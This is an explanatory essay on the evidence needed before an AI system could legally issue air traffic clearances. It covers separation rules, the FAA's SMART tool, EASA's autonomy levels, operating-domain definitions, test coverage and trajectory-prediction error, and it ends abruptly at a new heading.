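# When AI Should Be Given Legal Authority to Control Air Traffic: Testing It Against Human Controllers

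## How air traffic is controlled, and what legal autonomy would change

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers follow the traffic on radar or through the windows of a tower and tell pilots when to climb, turn, slow down, land or wait. They work for a service provider, the organisation that a state has certified or designated to control its airspace, such as NATS in the UK or the Air Traffic Organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Computers have helped for decades. They process radar signals, store flight plans and sound an alarm when two aircraft get too close, but a person still gives the pilot instructions.

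Researchers and service providers are now building AI systems that can work out such instructions themselves. Here, "legal autonomy" means legal permission for such a system to instruct a real aircraft without a human approving the instruction. What evidence would justify granting that permission? It would not make the system a legal person, and it could cover as little as one block of airspace on quiet nights.

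### One aircraft through one sector

Service providers divide their airspace into sectors, blocks that one controller or a small team can handle. En-route sectors contain the cruising part of a flight, between the climb from one airport and the approach to the next. Two controllers often share a busy en-route sector. One, the planner, agrees with neighbouring sectors on the heights at which aircraft will enter and leave, and the other talks to the pilots.

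In a hypothetical case, an airliner is flying east at 35,000 feet at a ground speed of 480 knots (nautical miles per hour). A few minutes before it reaches a sector boundary, its current controller offers the flight to the next sector's controller, who checks that there is room and accepts. The pilot then switches to the new sector's radio frequency and calls in.

The controller now has to predict where the airliner will be in ten or fifteen minutes. The flight plan gives the route, and radar gives the current speed and height. The controller must estimate much of the rest, because winds shift, heavy aircraft climb slowly, and some pilots start a manoeuvre sooner than others.

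The controller compares that prediction with the separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow between two aircraft. Under en-route radar, the minimum is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so aircraft may cross directly over each other with 1,000 feet between them. A predicted breach of the minimum is called a conflict, and an actual breach is called a loss of separation, even if the aircraft were never close to colliding.

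Suppose a second aircraft is flying north at the same height at 420 knots, and the two paths cross. The airliner is 60 nautical miles from the crossing point and the northbound aircraft 56. They cover 8 and 7 nautical miles a minute, so after *t* minutes the distance between them is

√((8*t* − 60)² + (7*t* − 56)²).

The distance between the two aircraft is smallest after about 7.7 minutes, at 2.6 nautical miles. That is a conflict, and the controller has found it more than seven minutes before the closest approach.

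The controller has several options. Slowing the northbound aircraft by 30 knots would increase the closest distance to 5.6 nautical miles, which satisfies the rule. But if the wind makes that aircraft 10 knots faster than expected, the distance drops to 4.6 nautical miles and the controller has a loss of separation. Descending it to 34,000 feet takes about a minute, and once it is level there the wind no longer matters. Controllers call separation "ensured" when the spacing will hold without further instructions, even if winds, climb rates or pilot responses vary. The descent meets that standard, whereas the speed reduction would need continued monitoring. However, the aircraft burns more fuel at the lower altitude, and another aircraft may already be using 34,000 feet.

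The controller chooses the descent and issues a clearance, an authorisation or instruction that the pilot must follow except in defined cases such as an emergency. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for a wrong height or call sign, because a pilot who has misheard will repeat the mistake. In some airspace the controller instead sends the clearance as a text message over a data link, and the pilot answers by pressing a button. The controller then watches the height readout. If the height has not changed after a minute, the controller still has time to turn one of the aircraft. After the crossing, the northbound flight can climb again, and the controller hands each aircraft to its next sector at the height the two sectors have agreed.

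In practice, a controller does this for a dozen or more flights at once, all at different stages. Choosing the clearance looks like the step best suited to a computer, but a system doing the whole job would also have to catch wrong readbacks and notice when an aircraft had not started its descent.

### What happens if the controller fails

Two automatic systems back up the controller. On the ground, software compares radar tracks and raises an alert when two aircraft seem likely to breach the minimum separation within a couple of minutes. In the air, large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, calculates how quickly they are closing and first warns the pilots of the traffic. At cruising height, it then orders a climb or descent roughly 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If both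 aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

Pilots must obey a TCAS order even when it contradicts the controller. A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 showed why. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend while their TCAS was ordering a climb. The crew followed the controller, but a Boeing cargo aircraft on a crossing path was descending on its own TCAS order. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now state explicitly that TCAS takes priority, and a controller who learns that a pilot is following it must stop steering that aircraft until the pilot reports that the danger has passed.

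Pilots must already follow instructions from one machine, TCAS, without a controller's approval, but TCAS is a narrow precedent for legal autonomy. It acts for about half a minute, directs aircraft only up or down, and intervenes when the alternative may be a collision. It is not designed to preserve the 5-mile minimum separation, and the aircraft are often already closer than that when it intervenes. An AI system with authority over a sector would make ordinary decisions all day, most of them in situations where a competent human could have done the same.

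### Planning the flow, advising, and deciding separation

News reports about "AI air traffic control" often conflate jobs in which errors have very different consequences. Flow planners work hours or more ahead, comparing the number of flights airlines want to operate with what each airport and sector can take, then delaying departures or changing routes to fit. A poor plan causes delay or overloads a controller, but it does not itself send an aircraft through another's altitude. Advice to a controller comes minutes ahead, as a conflict warning or a suggested clearance, and the controller may ignore it. Deciding separation means choosing the clearance that will go to the aircraft, as in the crossing above.

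The FAA's new AI tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), does the planning job. In June 2026 the agency chose Air Space Intelligence to supply SMART and the larger data system it belongs to, under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. The announcement, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), presents SMART as a way to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. It says SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". In context, "conflicts" seems to mean too many flights due to use the same airspace or runway at the same time, rather than two aircraft about to pass too close, which is what a controller would mean by the word. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, speaks of "scheduling conflicts" in the same announcement. A fact sheet, the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*,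 calls the tool a "planning layer" and leaves responsibility for separation with controllers.

A SMART recommendation also passes through several people before it has any effect, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). The software draws on some 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Specialists in Washington review the results and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities in charge of the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

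The FAA's early plan was to start SMART in en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Limited operations began on 21 September 2026 with flights at three airports around Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, gave the agency's results to that point: SMART had helped to find new routes for 180 flights, each of which was on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, all from the Washington trial. These results would be weak evidence even for a nationwide planning tool, and because they measure only delay and fuel, they have no bearing on whether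 an AI system can keep aircraft apart.

Members of Congress objected from the first day. The tool had launched in the region where an airliner and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. Rep. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called SMART "an unproven AI air traffic control system" in a statement on the launch, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). He had heard that controllers had no say in its design and no training on it before it went into use. Some of the alarm seems to have come from treating a planning tool as one that controls aircraft. By early October, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

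More than two dozen lawmakers made more searching criticisms in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They asked for a pause and raised questions that also make sense for a planning tool. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its standard safety risk document, whether it had skipped or shortened any review to meet the launch date, and how the software performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the government had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. For AI in that category, White House guidance requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators.

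The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use, and asked which measures would decide its success. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion on day 50, and its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, had by then reported that the House transportation committee wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. In late November, House Democrats were again asking about testing, training and oversight, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. These events show a safety agency widening the use of an AI tool before publishing the standard the tool was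 supposed to meet. They don't show that SMART is unsafe, but expanding it this way would be much more serious if it were issuing clearances.

An unrelated failure helped to establish how far SMART is from doing that. On 13 November, trouble in the FAA's telecommunications network led the agency to hold departures across the country for more than four hours, and reporters asked whether the new AI was to blame. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART had no connection to ERAM or STARS (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). American controllers follow aircraft on ERAM in the en-route centres and on STARS around airports. A tool with no link to either system cannot put a clearance on a controller's screen or send one to a cockpit.

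NATS has tested an AI system called Aimee at Heathrow, where low cloud can hide the top of the 87-metre control tower. Controllers who cannot see the runway have to leave more time between landings. In a non-operational trial that NATS announced in 2019, Aimee interpreted images of the runway from high-definition cameras so that it could notify the controller when a landing aircraft had cleared it. Even if such a tool were in full use, the controller would still give the next landing clearance, relying on the tool's report that the runway was clear. A false report could be very dangerous, so a tool that only advises is not automatically low-risk.

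ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, comes nearest to deciding separation. Eurocontrol's centre at Maastricht controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Eurocontrol wants the software to find conflicts and work out clearances to solve them. It would help controllers at first and eventually, in simple traffic, send clearances itself under supervision. This is still a plan for a prototype, so it doesn't amount to experience with live traffic. No operational system is known to make separation decisions in a controller's place.

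### Ability, authority and responsibility

People call a system "autonomous" for different reasons, and the differences matter when someone applies for a permit. One reason is technical ability, meaning that the system can do the whole task unaided under stated conditions, which tests can establish. In Project Bluebird, a British research project, AI agents control simulated traffic, so they can demonstrate technical ability without having any legal authority.

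Pilots have to follow the clearances they receive, so the sender must have been given the legal authority to issue them. A test score does not confer that authority, although a regulator may require one before granting it. Authority is also distinct from responsibility for the result. The responsible party must explain a loss of separation, fix its causes and perhaps pay for it, and software can do none of these in any sense that a court would recognise. A service provider could be fully responsible for clearances that no employee had seen.

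A trainee controller near the end of the course may be able to run a sector but has no licence to do it alone. The trainee talks to real aircraft while an instructor listens, ready to intervene. The instructor does not approve each clearance but is still responsible for the traffic. Legal autonomy for an AI system could begin with a similar arrangement. The comparison is imperfect because instructors have been trainees and have a fair idea of the mistakes trainees make, but they may be much less able to anticipate a machine's mistakes.

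Human approval is also not always an effective check. The lawmakers who wrote about SMART pointed to long-standing research on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. They asked how much weight staff were supposed to give the tool's recommendations, and whether anyone could override one after local managers had accepted it. This concern is stronger for a controller who gets a suggested clearance every half minute and accepts nearly all of them. Legally, the controller has made each decision, but in practice the system may be making them, with the controller only adding a short delay.

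The approval step's contribution to safety therefore needs to be measured. If controllers using an advisory tool often reject its clearances, and are usually right to, removing their approval would remove a real defence. If they almost never reject one, the tool may be very good or the controllers may be inattentive, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to determine which.

### Where approval disappears on EASA's scale

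In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much of a task people hand to them. Level 1 is assistance to a human, level 2 is human-AI teaming and level 3 is advanced automation, and each level has two parts. A level 1A system helps people gather and analyse information, and a 1B system helps them make decisions. At level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the system carries out decisions under the user's direction. At 2B, collaboration, it decides and acts under the user's supervision. At 3A a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and at 3B no one supervises.

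EASA's scale has to cover all of aviation, from cockpit assistants to the inspection of corroded parts, so EASA did not define it in terms of clearances. It applies to the two crossing aircraft roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system does about the conflict | Who approves the clearance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Shows that the aircraft will pass 2.6 nautical miles apart | The controller |
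| 1B | Suggests a descent to 34,000 feet | The controller |
| 2A | Sends the descent by data link once the controller has chosen it, and checks the reply | The controller |
| 2B | Chooses and sends the descent while a controller watches and can countermand it | No one |
| 3A | Does the same, and calls a person when it meets something it cannot handle | No one |
| 3B | Does the same with no person supervising | No one |

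On this reading, human approval of each clearance disappears between 2A and 2B, within the level whose name suggests teamwork. A system therefore needs legal autonomy before level 3, as soon as it issues its own clearances while a controller watches. The boundary between 2A and 2B can be unclear. A controller might give a standing direction, such as "solve crossings like this one by descending the slower aircraft", which the system then applies forty times in a shift. The controller has directed all forty clearances but has not approved any of them individually. A permit would have to specify whether a standing direction counts as approval.

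From level 2B upwards, the remaining people have very different tasks depending on the level. The supervisor at 2B has to follow the traffic closely enough to spot a bad clearance in time. A person at 3A may be doing something else when the alert sounds, and must first work out what is going on. If a request for "autonomy" does not specify the level, a regulator cannot tell what the tests should have covered.

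EASA's guidance also covers the levels unevenly. The second issue sets objectives for levels 1 and 2, which the agency describes as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. Its two worked examples from air traffic management, one for predicting climb and descent rates and one for spacing aircraft on the approach to a runway, both give people figures to act on. For level 3 it offers only a baseline, and EASA promised a further document. A developer seeking supervised authority at 2B could therefore start from published objectives, but would have no worked example of a system that issues clearances.

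## Defining the operating domain

A developer seeking any level of authority for a system must state the conditions in which the system would use it: which airspace, how many aircraft, what weather and equipment, and which hours. These conditions make up the operating domain. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers call it the operational design domain (ODD). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats the usual definition, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic. Just as a robotaxi company may limit its cars to one city in dry weather, an air traffic service provider could limit an AI system to one sector at night.

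Staff need a defined operating domain to know when they may use the system, and a regulator needs one to know which conditions the test results apply to. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described assurance as evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggested that authorities ask applicants where the domain's boundaries are and what the system should not be used for.

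The answers have to be checkable. A supervisor can check a limit of "at most 12 aircraft" by counting, but would have to judge what qualifies as "light traffic". *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) gives another reason for precise boundaries: engineers need them to measure how much of a domain their tests cover.

### The system's domain and the model's domain

EASA's guidance uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for its machine-learning component. The car industry uses only the second term, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that car engineers apply it to the whole vehicle. This makes it easy to misread one literature after the other. Below, "operating domain" refers to the whole system, and "the model's domain" refers to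 the machine-learning component.

In European air traffic law, a system consists of procedures, people and equipment. An AI system for a sector therefore includes the staff on duty, the data link and the ordinary software around the model, and its operating domain needs limits for all of them. The model has its own, more detailed domain, which gives the range of every input and may include quantities that no controller would think of as operating conditions, such as the share of radar reports that arrive incomplete. EASA wants developers to trace the parameters of the model's domain back to the operating domain where they can, and to use them to choose training data and monitor incoming data once the system is in service.

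The model's operating domain is often smaller than the system's. EASA gives the example of weather, where a developer may set stricter limits for the model than for the system. Suppose a sector may stay open with a thunderstorm in one corner, but the developer never trained the model on flights weaving around storms. Some other part of the system, either conventional software or a controller, then has to handle those flights. If the application doesn't specify which, it overstates what the system can do.

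In exceptional cases, EASA also allows the model to be trained on a wider range of conditions than the system may handle. A developer might train the model on up to 15 aircraft although the system may handle only 12, so that 12 is not at the edge of the training data. Limits can also depend on each other. For example, a sector might take 12 aircraft in clear weather but only 8 when storms block part of it.

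EASA lets developers choose how to document the operating domain. Werner and colleagues propose a standard table for each domain. They tried it on an airborne collision avoidance system and described the model's domain in more detail than earlier attempts had for the same use. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, had already contrasted their approach for aviation with the car industry's practice of building domains from driving scenarios.

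The terms could still change. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's first formal proposal for AI rules was also unfinished in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

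### A night sector

In a hypothetical upper en-route sector, an AI system would issue clearances from midnight to 05:00. It would handle at most 12 aircraft at once and 8 on average, all equipped with data link. A flight hour is one aircraft in the sector for one hour, so a night yields 8 × 5 = 40 flight hours and a year about 14,600. If each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross, the sector handles 160 flights a night.

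Much of the data needed to check such a domain already exists. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the en-route airspace over England and Wales that NATS controls from its London Area Control Centre. The simulation runs on NATS's own records and receives aircraft positions about every 6 seconds, along with flight plans, clearances, agreements between sectors and weather forecasts. The table uses similar data, but its limits are illustrative, and a real applicant would have to justify each one.

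| Parameter | Limit | How staff know it holds | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace and altitude | One mapped volume, 29,000 to 41,000 feet | Radar positions compared with the current map | A flight that must leave the volume early goes to a controller before it starts to climb or descend |
| Number and mix of aircraft | At most 12, all civil jets approved for 1,000-foot spacing | Flight plans and radar, counted now and 20 minutes ahead | At a forecast of 12, flow staff delay or reroute the next flight |
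| Conflict types | Two aircraft at a time, at most one of them changing height | Conflict-detection software | If solving one conflict would cause another, a controller gets both |
| Weather | No thunderstorm within 30 nautical miles; wind within 20 knots of forecast | Weather radar; wind calculated from aircraft data | A storm within 60 miles brings a controller to the desk |
| Surveillance | Every position less than 12 seconds old, from two independent sources | Time stamps; comparison of the sources | After one missed update, the system gives that aircraft more room |
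| Radio and data link | Voice radio working; every pilot answers data-link messages within 60 seconds | Connection status and reply times | After 40 seconds without a reply, a controller calls by voice |
| Neighbouring sectors | Open, and accepting flights at the agreed heights | Coordination records | The system sends no more flights towards a sector that is about to restrict entry |
| Hours | Midnight to 05:00 local time | Clock | The morning controller starts following the traffic at 04:30 |
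| Staffing | One qualified controller on duty for this sector alone | Desk log-on and a regular check that the controller responds | Nobody leaves until the relief has logged on |

Even the first row needs care, because a permit that gives only a sector's name could cover a different volume of airspace from one night to the next. Pepper and colleagues explain that the London centre's airspace has 32 basic sectors, which staff combine into larger blocks when demand is low. Between 5 and 15 blocks are usually open at a time, so a "sector" at 2 a.m. may be several daytime sectors joined together.

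The surveillance limit follows from the aircraft's speed. At 480 knots, an airliner covers 0.8 nautical miles in the 6 seconds between position reports. If one report goes missing, the aircraft flies 1.6 nautical miles between reports, nearly a third of the 5-mile separation minimum.

A limit of 12 aircraft has to be applied ahead of time, because nobody can stop a thirteenth airliner at the boundary. Twenty minutes earlier, it is 160 miles away and another sector can still slow or reroute it. The applicant should also prevent the system from switching on and off as the count moves between 12 and 13. One solution is to start the system only when the forecast peak is 10 or fewer, then let it continue up to 12. If traffic exceeds the limit anyway, a person has to take over, which is much harder than detecting the excess.

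### How far a result reaches

If the system performs well in this sector for a year, that is evidence about how it handles up to 12 aircraft cruising at night, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate to a daytime sector with 24. Twelve aircraft form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, any of which might come into conflict, while 24 form 276. Routes and cruising heights keep many of those pairs apart, so the number of conflicts need not quadruple, but it will probably grow faster than the traffic. The busier sector also has fewer empty levels for the system to move aircraft to. A sector with the same 12 aircraft near an airport would be a different test too, since most of them would be climbing or descending.

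The evidence can be limited inside the domain as well. A sector that averages 8 aircraft may spend very little time at 12. If it holds 11 or 12 aircraft for 5% of the time, that is 15 minutes a night, or about 91 hours a year, and most of those hours will have ordinary winds and working radar. The permit would still let the system handle 12 aircraft in the worst permitted wind, while one surveillance source was close to its limit and the next sector was about to restrict entry, even if no one had ever tested those conditions together.

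### Measuring coverage

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to find such gaps. They divide the range of each parameter into intervals, or bins, and list every combination of one bin from each parameter. They then remove the combinations that are impossible or harmless. A combination counts as covered if at least one test falls inside it, and

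coverage = combinations covered / combinations required.

Only a coverage of 1 is enough, on their criterion.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds until they are closest and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. Setting aside the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed in their scenarios, left 192,000. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 533 feet in ten seconds, so in that time it cannot get within 100 feet of an aircraft flying level more than 633 feet above or below it. Leaving out these cases and those where the aircraft were moving apart vertically left 76,416 combinations to cover.

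The existing data, 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of the safety-relevant combinations, or 2.62%. They covered 6,455 of the full 192,000, so more than two-thirds of the combinations they reached were considered irrelevant to safety. Each combination reached had about 300 rows on average. The data were not designed for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS, but it shows the risk of judging a test by its size. A developer who reports millions of simulated flights may have run much the same few thousand situations repeatedly.

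The method also has limits. Stefani and colleagues stress that their last reduction, of about 60%, keeps every safety-relevant combination, but a far larger earlier one confines the result to encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. A combination also counts as covered after a single test, even if the system handled that test badly. The researchers accept this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

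A coarse version for the night sector could use three bands of traffic (up to 4 aircraft, 5 to 8, and 9 to 12), four types of conflict, three bands of wind error, and two states each for surveillance (normal or close to the limit) and the neighbouring sectors (normal or about to restrict entry). That gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Suppose that the top traffic band occurs 20% of the time, the top wind band 5%, surveillance close to the limit 1%, and a neighbour about to restrict entry 4%. If these were independent, all four would coincide 0.0004% of the time, or about 26 seconds of the 1,825 hours the sector is open each year, divided among four types of conflict. Live operation will never provide enough data on these combinations, so the developer has to simulate them.

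These conditions are probably not independent, though. A line of storms can make the wind forecast wrong, close a neighbouring sector and push extra flights into this one, all in the same hour. Multiplying the separate percentages would then make the combination look much rarer than it is. Past records give a better estimate if they go back far enough to include such combinations.

### How much real time falls inside

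Coverage treats every combination alike, however rare. A service provider also needs to know how often the real sector would satisfy all the limits at once. If its records are good, it can easily calculate this by going through past nights minute by minute and dividing the number of minutes in which every limit held by the total. NATS would have plenty of data, since the archive that Pepper and colleagues use holds more than 20 million flights going back to 2016.

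In a hypothetical year, traffic is outside its limits for 40 hours, weather for 60 and surveillance for 10, with 15 hours of overlap. The sector is therefore outside its domain for 95 of its 1,825 hours and inside it 94.8% of the time. The 14,600 flight hours are an upper limit on those inside the domain. The provider should recount them rather than subtract 5.2%, because the excluded hours include the busiest ones.

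The number of interruptions matters as well. Ninety-five hours could mean 19 whole nights, which staff might predict from the weather forecast. It could also mean a thousand interruptions of under six minutes, or nearly three a night, each requiring a controller to take over and then give control back. The percentage is the same in both cases, but the system would hardly be worth having in the second.

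Another useful figure is the share of operating time spent in combinations that the tests covered. Tests of 100 of the 144 combinations might account for 99% of the time. The remaining 1% is still 18 hours a year, and it probably contains the hardest traffic. An applicant would need to publish both figures to give a fair picture, because the 99% alone would overstate the coverage and the 100 out of 144 alone would perhaps understate it.

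### Boundaries drawn after the results

A developer who finds that the system performs badly in some conditions can exclude them from its operating domain. This is normal during development. EASA expects developers to revise the model's domain several times, and even suggests that they stop once the model performs well enough. It becomes a problem if the developer changes the boundary after the final test and keeps the old results.

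An AI system might fail 20 of 1,000 test runs, with 100 runs in each of ten traffic patterns. The failures per pattern are 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Excluding the three worst patterns leaves 8 failures in 700 runs, so the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.1%. But chance alone could easily produce this spread. If all ten patterns were equally difficult, the system would still fail 2% of the time in the remaining seven, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from drawing the boundary to exclude the patterns that happened to have the most failures.

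The remedy is for the developer to file a dated definition of the operating domain with the regulator before the final test. The developer can narrow the domain later for a good reason, but must then repeat the test on traffic not used in the earlier one.

### Conditions that nobody can detect

Some limits look precise but are useless in operation because controllers can't check them. "No unusually heavy aircraft" is one such limit, since controllers do not normally know an aircraft's exact weight. Weight affects how fast an aircraft climbs, and Pepper and colleagues list it, along with airline procedures and the pilot's intentions, among the uncertainties that make real flight paths differ from predicted ones. The developer can replace the limit with something measurable, such as the climb rate over the past minute, or show that the system works across the full range of plausible weights.

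Data link has a similar gap. A connection signal shows that the equipment works, but not whether the crew has read the message. The reply time in the table is a substitute, but it comes late. A sensor can also fail without anyone noticing, so the table requires two sources of position data. If radar and the aircraft's broadcast position disagree, staff know there is an error even if they cannot tell which source is wrong. A cautious permit would treat an unknown value as out of limits.

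Checking the range of each input separately also misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range. EASA therefore wants developers to plan how to detect data unlike the model's training data, in addition to monitoring the model's operating domain.

### Events that no parameter describes

An emergency can occur while every limit in the table still holds, because the parameters describe the state of the sector rather than events within it. For example, a night sector at 3 a.m. might have seven aircraft, light winds and perfect radar when a passenger on one of the aircraft has a heart attack and the pilot wants to turn round and descend at once.

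Excluding medical emergencies from the domain would not help, because nobody can know in advance that a night will pass without one. Listing more situations would not solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls it impossible to list every conceivable situation in road traffic, and air traffic has its own unexpected events, such as radio failures, hijackings and military aircraft where none should be. Simulations are only beginning to deal with these. Pepper and colleagues accept that a full safety evaluation would include radio failures and airspace intrusions, but leave them largely to future work.

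An applicant can specify a minimum response to anything unusual. The system should recognise standard signals, such as an emergency transponder code or a distress call, and alert a controller to any message it can't interpret. The system has to keep other aircraft clear of the one in trouble until the controller is ready. Testers can check this by inserting emergencies into otherwise ordinary traffic.

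The domain also needs to list tasks, because a test may not cover all of them. Project Bluebird's exam for AI agents, for example, left out warning pilots about nearby traffic. A good result on that exam doesn't show that an agent can give those warnings, even in perfect weather with three aircraft.

### Traffic that drifts

A domain that fits the sector in the first year may fit it badly in the fifth, because a small rise in traffic can greatly increase the time spent outside the domain. Suppose the domain is limited to 12 aircraft, and the number in the sector varies randomly around an average of 8, following a Poisson distribution, with no smoothing by flow staff. The count would exceed 12 about 6% of the time. If traffic grew by 3% a year, the average would reach 9 in four years, and the count would exceed 12 about 12% of the time.

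That kind of drift is visible because the system keeps reaching its limit, but a change within the limits is harder to notice. The average could rise from 8 to 10 without the count ever passing 12, and the system would then spend much more time in the part of the domain with the least evidence. Airlines also buy new aircraft that climb differently, and airspace designers move routes. Old records can mislead too, because an archive that starts in 2016 includes the pandemic, when the skies over Europe were unusually empty.

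The model won't adapt by itself, because EASA's second issue covers only models that the developer freezes before approval. Under that guidance, developers should look for "model drift", a growing mismatch between the real environment and the training data. For the night sector, the provider could repeat the minute-by-minute count every month and compare the whole distribution of traffic, winds and conflict types with the one in the original tests. If the top traffic band has gone from 20% of the time to 35%, the first year's average results no longer describe the system's present work, even though it has never left its domain.

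## Measuring prediction accuracy, consistency and response

Once a developer has fixed the operating domain, testers have to decide what to measure within it. Controlling two crossing aircraft means predicting where they will go, choosing a clearance and getting it to a pilot in time, and a system can do one of these well and another badly. Comparing the system with human controllers also requires the same measurements for both. These are often harder to get for controllers, because software can log every prediction it makes, while controllers don't say or write down most of theirs.

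### Where the aircraft will be

Trajectory error is the gap between an aircraft's predicted and actual positions. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, split it into along-track error (parallel to the aircraft's heading), cross-track error (at right angles to it) and vertical error. For each of these, testers take *N* predictions made the same time ahead, *τ*, and calculate the mean absolute error:

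MAE(*τ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ |actual − predicted|.

Testers have to report the look-ahead time because some errors grow with it. A predictor that assumes 480 knots for an aircraft flying at 470 is off by 0.8 nautical miles after five minutes and 2.5 after fifteen. *Kalman Filtering Based Flight Management System Modeling for AAM Aircraft* (2026) describes the standard model, in which along-track error grows in proportion to flight time, while cross-track error stays constant because modern navigation equipment keeps aircraft close to their routes.

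*Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) tests a method for predicting when climbing aircraft will level off and when descending aircraft will reach the bottom of their descent. It uses 29 days of UK radar data from September 2019, six of which were kept for the test. The baseline was BADA, Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance. BADA predictions made at the start and never updated were wrong by an average of 96 seconds in climbs and 112 in descents. The paper's method starts with up to 400 performance profiles learned from past flights and, at each radar update, gives more weight to those that match what the aircraft is doing. Its average errors were 5.2 seconds in climbs and 6.6 in descents.

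Those averages are less impressive than they look. The method makes a new prediction after every radar update, so the averages mix predictions made many minutes ahead with easy ones made just before the aircraft levels off. The paper reports a 65% improvement in descents, but that is relative to a simple filter that was wrong by 18.6 seconds. The improvement is 34% relative to BADA, which was wrong by only 9.9 seconds when restarted from the aircraft's current height at each update. For climbing Boeing 787-10s, the new method did slightly worse than the simple filter (6.3 seconds against 5.6). It had only 61 training climbs for that type, compared with almost 17,000 for the Boeing 737-800.

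In their work on the digital twin, Pepper and colleagues tested a related predictor on a week of 737-800 descents. Its average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute, if it persisted, would still exceed the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum in under two minutes. Controllers did not make the same predictions in either study, so the results show that the software predicts better than BADA but not how it compares with people.

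To get human figures, a tester could freeze the display, ask controllers to mark where each aircraft will be in five and ten minutes, and apply the same formula. Controllers would probably do worse than good software, partly because they seldom need exact positions. They need to know which of two aircraft will pass in front and by how much, so it would be fairer to ask them how close the two will get.

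The way researchers calculate published scores can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *ASCENT* (2026), which predicts flight paths around airports without control towers, reports the average error over the whole path and the error at its end. Following standard practice, it has the model produce several candidate paths, up to 20 in one comparison, and scores only the one closest to the actual path, but a controller has to act before knowing which candidate that is. In similar airspace, *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the look-ahead time grew, and noted that many earlier studies gave results only for particular look-ahead times.

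Testers also have to decide whether to give the predictor later clearances. Radar data alone cannot reveal that a controller is about to order a climb, and *V2TATC* (2026) points out that such an instruction can change an aircraft's motion within seconds. Keane and colleagues avoid the problem by restarting the prediction at each clearance. They also measure error over single 6-second radar updates, but low error over 6 seconds is little evidence of accuracy over ten minutes. An AI system in charge of a sector would have its own planned clearances but not those of neighbouring sectors, so testers should give the predictor exactly that information.

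### Finding the conflicts

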